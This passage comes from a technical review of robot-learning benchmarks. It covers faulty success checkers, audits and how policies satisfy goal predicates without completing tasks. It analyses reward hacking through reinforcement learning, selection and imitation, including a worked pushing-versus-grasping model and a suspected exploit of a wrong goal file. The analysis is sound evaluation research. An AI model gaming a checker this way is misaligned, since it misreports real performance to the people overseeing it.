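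The same scanning task shows more clearly how a checker can decide a ranking. The robot has to line up the scanner with the object, and the released checker allows a sideways error of 25 millimetres. ProbeFlow leads the original policy by 36 to 31 per cent at that limit, but the original leads by 58 to 50 per cent when the limit is 50 millimetres. The instruction doesn't specify either limit, so it provides no basis for choosing between the rankings.

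### Why the rankings held in one study and reversed in the other

The two studies seem to disagree about whether faulty checkers change who wins. Most of the difference comes from what they compare. A repair changes the gap between two policies by the difference between its effects on them:

new gap = old gap + (change for policy 1 − change for policy 2)

On RoboTwin 2.0, Song and colleagues' repairs lowered the five policies' scores by 2.7 to 3.9 points but did not change their ranking. The gap between any two policies changed by at most about 1.2 points, and all but one of the gaps between neighbours in the ranking were at least 3.4 points. The exception was the 0.8-point gap between the two LingBot policies, which both lost 3.1 points.

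These averages cover 50 tasks, so even a drastic repair to one task's checker changes them little. X-VLA's loss of 75 points on the bell task lowers its average by only 1.5 points. The gain of nine points on the shoe task would raise the original π0.5's average by less than 0.2 points. Chen and colleagues report most of their reversals on single tasks, where averaging doesn't shrink the effect.

They also compare variants of one policy, which tend to have similar scores. A 3-point gap disappears much more easily than the 19-point gap between X-VLA and π0.5. If Song and colleagues had ranked their policies on the bell task alone, they would surely have seen large shifts too, since one policy kept all its successes and another lost all of its own.

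The choice of tasks may also have helped produce the reversals. Chen and colleagues began with tasks on which an accelerated policy had beaten the original, and some of those wins will have been luck. Where a repair required new episodes, the original would therefore tend to catch up even if the repair did nothing. This doesn't apply to repairs that only re-score old recordings. Not every repair put the original ahead. On LIBERO-PRO's variants with changed goals, the original's score rose from 8.6 to 20.0 per cent, but it finished last.

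A leaderboard that averages over dozens of tasks, with gaps of several points between methods, probably ranks them correctly despite its faulty checkers. Someone needs to look at the episodes to confirm that one method beats a similar method on a particular task.

### When a repair causes the opposite error

Both teams add conditions to stop false acceptances and remove conditions to stop false rejections. Either kind of repair can introduce the opposite error, and the bin task is a good place to see it. Here is how four ways of getting a bottle into the bin fare before and after the repair:

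| What the robot does | Intended? | Original checker | With the gripper condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifts the bottle and lets go above the bin | Yes | Accepts | Accepts |
| Knocks the bottle off the table, and it rolls in | No | Accepts | Rejects |
| Lifts the bottle and tosses it in from the side | Yes | Accepts | Rejects |
| Sweeps the bottle off the table with the gripper over the bin | No | Accepts | Accepts |

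The condition corrects the classification of the second row but makes the third wrong. The last row assumes that the condition tests only the gripper's position, as Chen and colleagues first describe it. Whether the third row is an error depends on whether the goal includes the method, since anyone who wanted the bottle lowered into the bin would also call the toss a failure. A direct test of whether the gripper had held the bottle would be closer to the instruction to pick it up, and would classify all four rows correctly.

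Removing a condition is risky for the same reason. In the QR code task, the robot has to turn a sign so that its code faces the right way. Chen and colleagues removed the requirements that the sign be at table height and that the gripper have released it, because the instruction mentions neither. A robot that holds the sign in the air at the right angle now passes. The original π0.5 gained ten points from this change and ProbeFlow gained one, so their new ranking depends on whether a sign still in the gripper counts as a success. The repair matches the literal instruction, but someone who wanted to scan the code on the table might not accept it.

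Song and colleagues' one-second rule could also cause false rejections when combined with the contact errors Zhou and colleagues found. If a robot places a can in a basket correctly and the physics engine throws it out half a second later, the original checker has already recorded a success, but the repaired checker is still counting the one second and records a failure.

A single checker can be both too strict and too lenient. Song and colleagues found that the checker for RoboTwin's "adjust bottle" task doesn't test the bottle's orientation. Chen and colleagues found that it restricts the bottle's lateral position, although the instruction doesn't. Their repair relaxed the position requirement but left the orientation untested.

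Changing either the checker or the instruction can bring the two into agreement, but rewriting the instruction seems better when the demonstrations show what the designers intended. In the handover task, Chen and colleagues kept the short instruction to grab the block and relaxed the checker, which raised π0.5's success rate from 18 to 29 per cent. As a result, the task no longer tests a handover. For a task about arranging blocks by size, they instead added the missing requirements to the instruction.

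### What the audits leave out

SimAudit's count is a lower bound because it includes only faults that the agent thought of, managed to stage and could show in pictures. The agent proposed 568 states for 142 tasks, the maximum of four per task, so a higher limit might well have revealed more defects. The bin task suggests that it would, because two studies each report a fault in the same few lines of its checker that the other doesn't mention. Song and colleagues report that the checker never tests whether the robot has let go of the bottle, while Chen and colleagues report that it never tests whether the robot picked the bottle up.

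Neither study shows that repairing the checker brought scores closer to the same policies' results on real robots. Zhou and colleagues compared simulated and real results after repairing the physics engine, and found that the simulated ranking of five models followed their ranking on a real robot. A similar test of repaired checkers would be useful, though it would take far more work than re-scoring recordings.

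Neither audit covers BEHAVIOR or ALFRED. Song and colleagues examined checkers that are hand-written functions for particular tasks, without quantifiers. Chen and colleagues examined benchmarks from the LIBERO family, whose task files resemble BDDL, but the bugs they found in those files concern the instructions, not the goal formulas.

No comparable audit of BDDL goals seems to exist. The closest work is by Shi and colleagues, who had a language model compare 50 released definitions with their instructions. They did not run the checker on simulator states to see what it would do. Auditors also can't compare two versions of a BEHAVIOR-1K goal, because Li and colleagues collected only one definition for each activity.

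Quantified goals would need a somewhat different audit. *Embodied Agent Interface* (2024), a benchmark for language models that plan household tasks, reports that a BEHAVIOR task has 6.7 literals and 4,164 goal options on average. Four guesses per task would cover very few of those options, but an auditor can find false acceptances by inspecting a few options picked at random from the list. In the faulty goal for three packed lunches, 15 of every 16 accepted arrangements were wrong, so two random picks would expose the mistake more than 99 per cent of the time.

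False rejections are harder to find this way, since a state that the goal wrongly excludes isn't on the list. Someone has to think of a good outcome and test whether the goal accepts it, as SimAudit's agent does. An auditor could look for faults in the formula without a physics simulator. Shi and colleagues' symbolic program evaluates a BDDL goal within milliseconds, so the auditor could describe hundreds of end states as lists of facts and quickly check the verdicts. To find faults in the grounding, such as an apple no longer counting as "inside" when it rises above the rim, the auditor would still have to stage the scene in the simulator.

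Auditing a whole benchmark doesn't look prohibitively expensive. At SimAudit's average price, auditing all 1,000 BEHAVIOR activities would cost about $780 and take about 300 hours of computing, though larger scenes and longer tasks would probably raise both figures. Auditing ALFRED should cost less because its 2,685 tasks share seven formulas.

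## How policies satisfy a predicate without finishing the task

An audit can show that a checker accepts a mouse held in the air above its stand, but not why a policy would leave it there. Policies can reach wrongly accepted states in at least four ways: accident, imitation of demonstrations that stop too early, selection of the highest-scoring version, and reinforcement learning, which makes a policy repeat rewarded actions. Accidents mostly stay rare, but if the reward comes from the predicate, reinforcement learning can turn one into the policy's usual method.

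### Four routes to the same wrong verdict

An accident is a failed attempt that happens to end in a state the predicate accepts. For example, one of Chen and colleagues' accelerated policies knocked a bottle off the table, and the bottle rolled into the bin's region. The policy's training doesn't favour such outcomes, so they should be about as rare after training as before.

A policy trained by imitation reproduces its demonstrations, including where they end. If each recording stops at the first accepted state, and the predicate becomes true slightly too early, the training data lack the rest of the task. To train their 2026 policy for BEHAVIOR, Larchenko and colleagues cut every demonstration at the moment of success. BEHAVIOR's test for "on top" doesn't check the gripper, so in a chore that ends with a cup on a table, the cut may remove the frames in which the operator lets go. The damage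 is probably small, because longer chores contain many earlier releases the policy can learn from.

Leaving those frames in caused a different problem. In the 2025 training data, the operator often kept acting after finishing the task, and Larchenko and colleagues found that this often led their earlier policy to stop before meeting the goal. On ten tasks they reviewed in both years, the failures they attributed to a wrong order of actions fell from 13.0 episodes to 6.7 (if an episode had several causes, they divided it among those causes). Other changes to the policy may explain part of the drop. These were genuine failures rather than false acceptances, but they suggest that the end of a recording affects where a policy stops.

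Imitation learning can also pass on a predicate's errors if the checker decides which demonstrations to keep. *RoboHarness-RL* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, to control a robot by calling tools that find objects, plan grasps and move the arm. The small model learned from episodes performed by a much larger model, GPT-6 Astra. It used 393 episodes on RoboTwin 2.0 and 781 on LIBERO-PRO, all of which had passed the official check. If the check wrongly accepted any of these episodes, the small model was trained to copy them.

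Selection requires no training on the predicate. A team saves many versions of a policy, tests them and keeps the one with the highest success rate. If some versions satisfy the predicate without finishing the task more often than others, they are more likely to be kept. Accident or selection could explain the accelerated policies, since the methods that speed them up involve no training.

Reinforcement learning runs a policy through many attempts and makes the actions in high-reward attempts more likely. If the reward depends only on whether the predicate is satisfied, an attempt that satisfies it without finishing the task gets the same reward as one that finishes the task.

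A recording of one episode usually can't show which route led to it, because the final state may be the same in all four cases. That takes the policy's history or a further experiment:

| Route | Pattern to look for | Experiment that would help to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Accident | Rare, and different each time | Repeat the episode from slightly different starting positions; the success should mostly disappear |
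| Imitation | The policy stops where the demonstrations stop | Retrain on recordings that continue to the real end; the policy should then finish |
| Selection | The chosen version does it more often than the rejected ones | Re-score every saved version with a repaired checker |
| Reinforcement learning | It becomes more common from one training round to the next | Train again from the same starting point with a repaired predicate as the reward |

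Song and colleagues re-scored episodes and found that released policies reach states that the original checkers wrongly accept, for instance by stopping above a bell instead of pressing it. But they tested finished policies and didn't trace how each one learned its behaviour. The scripted experts' episodes pass the repaired checkers, which is some evidence that the policies didn't learn this behaviour by imitating the experts, unless someone trimmed the recordings before training.

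### How a reward turns grasping into pushing

Suppose a robot has to pick up a can and set it on a mat, but the predicate tests only whether the can is on the mat. The policy grasps the can in 95 per cent of its attempts and completes the task in 30 per cent of those attempts. In the other 5 per cent, it pushes the can across the table. Pushing makes the predicate true 80 per cent of the time but never fulfils the instruction, because the robot doesn't pick the can up.

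Let q be the share of attempts in which the policy pushes. Then

measured success = 0.30 × (1 − q) + 0.80 × q

true completion = 0.30 × (1 − q)

At the start, q is 0.05, so measured success is 28.5 + 4 = 32.5 per cent and true completion is 28.5 per cent. The checker overstates the policy's success by four points, about as much as the repairs to RoboTwin's checkers took from π0.5. If training on the predicate then moves the policy towards pushing, the two numbers separate:

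| Share of pushes | Measured success | True completion | Share of recorded successes that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 32.5% | 28.5% | 12% |
| 25% | 42.5% | 22.5% | 47% |
| 50% | 55% | 15% | 73% |
| 75% | 67.5% | 7.5% | 89% |
| 95% | 77.5% | 1.5% | 98% |
| 100% | 80% | 0% | 100% |

A researcher who sees only the second column sees a policy that gets better throughout.

Group relative policy optimization, the training method Li and colleagues used for RoboHarness-RL, helps explain how policies learn to satisfy a predicate without finishing the task. The policy makes eight attempts from the same starting state. The program subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, then makes the actions in above-average attempts more likely and those in below-average attempts less likely.

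Suppose seven of the eight attempts are grasps, two of which succeed, and the eighth is a push that triggers the predicate. The average reward is 3/8 = 0.375. Each of the three recorded successes is 0.625 above average, so the update encourages the push as much as a real completion. Each of the five failures is 0.375 below average. The seven grasps total 2 × 0.625 − 5 × 0.375 = −0.625, so the update discourages grasping overall, although it encourages the two grasps that worked.

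When the policy pushes 5 per cent of the time, about a third of such groups contain at least one push. Over many groups, the average push is 0.80 − 0.325 = 0.475 above the mean, and the average grasp is 0.025 below it.

The speed of the change depends on how often the program can compare the two methods. In the simplest model, with one adjustable preference between grasping and pushing, the pull towards pushing is

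pull = 0.50 × q × (1 − q)

where 0.50 is the difference between the two success rates. The pull is 0.024 at the start and 0.125 when the policy pushes half the time, about five times as strong. Measured success would therefore rise slowly at first and then quickly, which could easily look like a breakthrough in the robot's skill.

The calculation's least realistic assumption is that the policy doesn't get better at grasping. Reinforcement learning usually improves the intended behaviour too, and if grasps succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time, the same reward would favour grasping. In general, the reward favours a shortcut only while the checker accepts it more often than the intended method succeeds.

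Policies that are still bad at a task are therefore the most at risk of learning shortcuts. On LIBERO-PRO, Qwen3.5-9B succeeded in 1.8 per cent of episodes before any robot training and in 57.8 per cent after training on the teacher's demonstrations. A shortcut that the checker accepts half the time would pass far more often than the untrained model's attempts at the full task, but less often than the trained model's on average. On the long tasks, where the trained model succeeded only 24 per cent of the time, the shortcut would still pass more often.

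The same condition makes repairs easier, since they don't have to be perfect. A repaired predicate that still accepted 20 per cent of the pushes would be wrong fairly often, but it would steer this policy towards grasping, because 20 is less than 30.

A policy also has to try the shortcut before a reward can reinforce it. Training for RoboHarness-RL ran for 25 rounds of 96 episodes, or about 48 episodes for each of RoboTwin's 50 tasks. A shortcut that the policy uses in 5 per cent of attempts has a 91 per cent chance of appearing at least once in 48 episodes. The chance is 5 per cent for a shortcut that it uses once in 1,000 attempts. A policy trained on a much larger scale would find more of the rare shortcuts.

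Selecting policies by measured success can also favour pushing, even without any reward. Suppose a team saves ten versions of the can policy, which push in anything from 0 to 20 per cent of attempts. The version that never pushes has a measured success rate of 30 per cent, and all of those successes are real. The version that pushes most has a measured rate of 40 per cent but completes the task in only 24 per cent of attempts, so the team would keep its worst version. Selection can only choose among existing versions, though, while reinforcement learning can create a policy that pushes every time.

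A team can avoid this kind of selection by deciding in advance which version to report. Li and colleagues reported the round 25 version of RoboHarness-RL, which passed 586 of 800 LIBERO-PRO episodes, although the round 24 version had passed 588. This suggests that they didn't simply pick the highest-scoring version, though scores may have influenced other choices.

### When pushing is a fair solution

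Robots learned such shortcuts well before these benchmarks existed. In 2017, Popov and colleagues at DeepMind rewarded a simulated arm for raising the underside of a red block, and it learned to flip the block over instead of stacking it.

A more recent example is "pushcut", a behaviour associated with *SimpleVLA-RL* (Li, Zuo and colleagues, 2025), a method for training robot policies by reinforcement learning. The trained policy reportedly pushes objects that the demonstrations grasp. This description doesn't establish whether the policy cheated or found a better solution. The demonstrations show one way to do the task, and a policy isn't wrong merely because it uses another.

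Whether pushing counts as completing the task depends on the instruction. If the instruction is to move a can next to a pot, a robot that slides the can there has done what the person asked. The 80 per cent of pushes that trigger the predicate are then real completions, and the policy in the last row of the table succeeds 80 per cent of the time. The rewards and the training are the same whether or not the instruction allows pushing, so no analysis of the training can show which case applies.

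Other instructions specify the method. In RoboTwin's shoe task, the instruction is to pick up the footwear and place it on the mat, so a robot that slides the shoe onto the mat hasn't done the first half. The same applies to instructions to lift a pot or hand a block from one arm to the other. Wording isn't a perfect guide, since someone who says "pick up the shoe and put it on the mat" may only care that the shoe ends up on the mat. But an evaluator who counts pushes as successes in these tasks has to argue that the person didn't mean the first half of the sentence.

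In some tasks, pushing is the obvious method. Li and colleagues describe a RoboTwin episode in which the robot has to open a laptop and the checker reports that it isn't open yet. The policy trained only on demonstrations keeps querying for information and repeating the check. After reinforcement learning, the policy pushes the lid further until the check succeeds. This seems fine if the required angle is reasonable, because a person would open a laptop in much the same way.

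Even when a push follows the instruction, a policy can learn to slide simulated objects that would tip over or stay put on a real table. This can happen if the simulated objects are too light, like RoboTwin's hammer, or if the friction is wrong. Repairing the predicate wouldn't fix this, because the fault is in the physics.

### BEHAVIOR's rewards in 2021

A policy can't learn to exploit a predicate that it never satisfies. Srivastava and colleagues tried reinforcement learning on the 12 simplest of BEHAVIOR's 100 activities, using the Q score, the benchmark's partial credit, as the reward. Policies that controlled the robot's individual movements ended with a Q of 0 on all 12 activities, averaged over three training runs. They never learned to make a single literal true, either by doing the task or by exploiting the predicate.

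The researchers then made the problem easier in steps. When they gave the policy ready-made actions, such as grasping an object or placing it inside another, it reached a Q of 0.13 on one activity, bringing in wood. When they also gave it complete information about the scene, it made some progress on five activities. It consistently reached a Q of 1 on two activities, but only when the researchers also turned off the physics so that every action had its intended result.

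They also trained policies on five much smaller tasks, each with a single literal and one or two objects. They write that all the agents succeeded when the objects always started in the same place, but the score for "sliced" was only 0.15. The scores for "on top", "soaked", "stained" and "cooked" were all 1. When the starting positions and the object models varied, the score for "on top" fell to 0.46 and the score for "stained" to 0.11.

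Even a score of 1 doesn't show what the policy learned. Under iGibson 2.0's threshold for "stained", a policy that wipes away half of a stain earns the same reward as one that cleans the whole table.

A reward based on partial credit can also favour stopping early, even when the predicate correctly remains false. In the pool-cleaning chore, if scrubbing is difficult, a policy may learn only to put the brush on the shelf, which earns part of the reward. The success rate would show that the task is unfinished, but the reward would continue to reinforce stopping early.

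Policies still failed to meet some goals in 2026. Larchenko and colleagues tested a system in which GPT-6 Astra briefly took over from their learned policy when that policy got stuck. On two chores, attaching a camera to a tripod and making cabinet doors, the system scored 0 in all eight test episodes, as did the learned policy on its own. The researchers point out that these chores give no credit for a part that is almost attached. Such a strict predicate is frustrating to train on, but it is hard to satisfy without finishing the task.

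### Practising with feedback from the goal predicate

For other chores, Larchenko and colleagues let the language model, GPT-6 Astra, practise before the test. In each session, it worked in one long conversation with a simulator running a training version of the chore. The model received the instruction, the goal definition, human demonstrations and notes from its practice on other chores.

The agent first listed the difficult parts of the chore, such as a grasp or an insertion. For each part, it saved the scene, made an attempt and checked which of the goal's conditions were true. If a part failed several times, the agent stepped through two or three human demonstrations of it, compared the motions with its own, restored the scene and tried again. When a part worked, it recorded the exact commands and measurements. Finally, it ran the whole chore from a fresh start without restoring the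 scene, and wrote a procedure for later copies of itself.

The team then froze the session and started each test episode with a copy of the conversation and notes, but without the feedback or the ability to save and restore scenes. The team never trained the model's weights. The procedure still resembles reinforcement learning in that the agent tries things and keeps what the predicate accepts. The lessons are in written notes instead of the network's weights, so people can read them.

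This feedback could teach an agent a hidden threshold, such as how near an egg must be to a tree to count as next to it. Learning this seems harmless and even useful, since it prevents false rejections. The feedback could also teach the agent to meet a requirement that is missing from the instruction, such as returning a brush to a shelf. The agent's score would then be a poor estimate of how it would do with the instruction alone.

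An agent could also learn a shortcut this way. If the goal for the Easter egg chore didn't require the eggs to leave their basket, an agent that carried the full basket to a tree would see the conditions become true and could record this as a recipe. Because the agent has the goal definition, it could also notice the missing condition by reading it, without any trial.

Larchenko and colleagues don't report any recipes that satisfy the predicate without finishing the task, and parts of their procedure make such recipes less likely. The agent always had the instruction, and it turned to human demonstrations when it was stuck, so its recipes probably resemble what people do. A reader could check this by comparing the recipes for the 14 chores that the agent handled in the competition with their instructions.

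The scores can't replace that comparison. In the last two days of practice, the team moved sessions to training versions with a new layout, and 8 of the agent's 17 first attempts there succeeded. On installing smoke detectors, the agent's average Q in the public test was 1.0, compared with 0.10 for the learned policy. These results show that practice carried over to new scenes, but a shortcut would also carry over if the goal was the same.

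The agent also made the opposite mistake, sometimes repeating its actions when a chore looked finished but didn't satisfy the predicate. During practice, feedback would have shown which condition was still false, but in the test the agent had to judge from camera images. A person might have considered some of these chores finished, though Larchenko and colleagues also describe real trouble with pouring and precise placement.

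The team also suggests using such feedback to create training demonstrations. They found that they could turn almost any failure of their learned policy into a 15- to 30-second recovery exercise with a goal that a program can check, such as making one BDDL condition true. GPT-6 Astra solved every exercise they tried, and they propose recording such solutions for the policy to imitate. If the agent solved an exercise by a shortcut, the policy would learn that shortcut without receiving a reward from the predicate.

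Neither Larchenko and colleagues nor Srivastava and colleagues report a policy that learned to exploit a BEHAVIOR goal, and Shridhar and colleagues report none for ALFRED. This is weak evidence that policies don't learn such exploits, because all three evaluations used the predicate itself to judge success, so an exploit would have looked like an ordinary success. Larchenko and colleagues reviewed recordings by hand to find out why episodes failed, but an exploit would be among the episodes that passed.

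### Success claims that the checker never rejected

RoboHarness-RL offers some evidence that reinforcement learning on a predicate can produce real improvement in a robot's performance. The reward was the official verdict minus a penalty, worth at most half a success, if the policy kept requesting information after a failed check instead of moving the robot. On LIBERO-PRO, the success rate rose from 57.8 to 73.3 per cent, and Li and colleagues report that no episode ended with a claim of success that the official check rejected.

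They present this as a sign that the policy doesn't declare success too early. But the result comes partly from their software, which makes a rejected claim almost impossible however the policy behaves. During an episode, the policy can run the official checker to see whether the task is complete. In the tool descriptions they print for RoboTwin, the software blocks the policy from ending the episode with a claim of success until this check has passed. The LIBERO-PRO tools follow the same structure.

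The failed episodes are more informative:

| Furthest stage reached | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| Never closed the gripper | 20 | 2 |
| Closed the gripper but held nothing | 20 | 18 |
| Held an object but never placed it | 38 | 6 |
| Placed an object, but the check failed | 260 | 188 |
| **All failed episodes** | 338 | 214 |

After training, 88 per cent of the failures followed a real placement, compared with 77 per cent before. On 183 starting states where both versions failed, the trained policy attempted to pick up and place something 3.2 times per episode, compared with 2.4 before training. If the policy had learned to avoid grasping, both figures should have fallen. Some of the 188 failures may be false rejections, because some of LIBERO's accepted regions are narrow.

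Studying failures, however, is a poor way to find a successful shortcut. In the example with the can, when the policy pushes half the time, grasps still account for 78 per cent of its failures because pushes rarely fail, while 73 per cent of its recorded successes are false. Someone who studied only the failures would see a robot that mostly grasps and sometimes misses. To find false acceptances, Li and colleagues would need to break down the 586 successes in a similar way, judging them against the instructions.

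Agreement with the checker can't replace that breakdown. If the policy's claims always agree with the checker, every claimed success is in the accepted set, but it may not be in the intended set. The reward, the tool that the policy consults and the final verdict all use the same predicate, so if the predicate accepts a wrong state, all three are wrong.

In the RoboTwin results, Qwen3.5-9B may have passed some tasks without finishing them. Before any robot training, it passed only 20 per cent of the clean test episodes, but it passed all five episodes in three of the 50 tasks: placing an empty cup, pressing a stapler and shaking a bottle. Song and colleagues found that the checker accepts a bottle that the robot has merely lifted, and recorded a policy that passed the stapler task without touching the stapler. A model that can run the checker at any time could lift the bottle, run the check,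 and stop when it passes. But the three tasks may simply be easy, and each had only five episodes. Only the recordings would show whether the robot shook the bottle.

### The left moka pot

One LIBERO-PRO result suggests that reinforcement learning may have taught the small model to satisfy a faulty goal. Li and colleagues highlight the task "put the left moka pot on the stove" as one that imitation couldn't solve. The teacher, GPT-6 Astra, failed all 21 attempts, so the small model had no demonstration to imitate and failed all ten test episodes. After reinforcement learning, it passed seven of the ten.

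This appears to be the task whose goal Chu and colleagues found to name the wrong pot. If so, the error would explain why the teacher failed 21 times in a row, because a teacher that keeps putting the left-hand pot on the stove, as instructed, can't pass a check that requires the right-hand one. The teacher completed 88 per cent of its finished LIBERO-PRO attempts overall, so that many consecutive failures would be very strange if the goal were correct.

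The seven successes then look much less like progress. During training, an attempt may have moved the right-hand pot by mistake and earned the full reward, making the program more likely to repeat that choice. This is consistent with reinforcement learning, because the behaviour was in none of the demonstrations, was absent after imitation, and appeared after training on the predicate.

The policy may instead have put the left pot on the stove, queried the checker, found that the goal was still unmet, and added the other pot. The left pot would then be where the person wanted it, with an unwanted one beside it. Alternatively, someone may have corrected the goal file between the two studies, although the teacher's 21 failures would then need another explanation. Recordings of the seven episodes would quickly show which explanation is right.

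The same training also made the policy better at following instructions. In another LIBERO-PRO task, the robot has to pick up the bowl that is next to the ramekin and put it on a plate. In Li and colleagues' side-by-side comparison of one episode, the policy trained only on demonstrations chooses the wrong bowl, while the one trained by reinforcement learning chooses the right one. The reward favours whichever object the goal file names, which corrected the choice of bowl but probably also caused the mistake with the pots.
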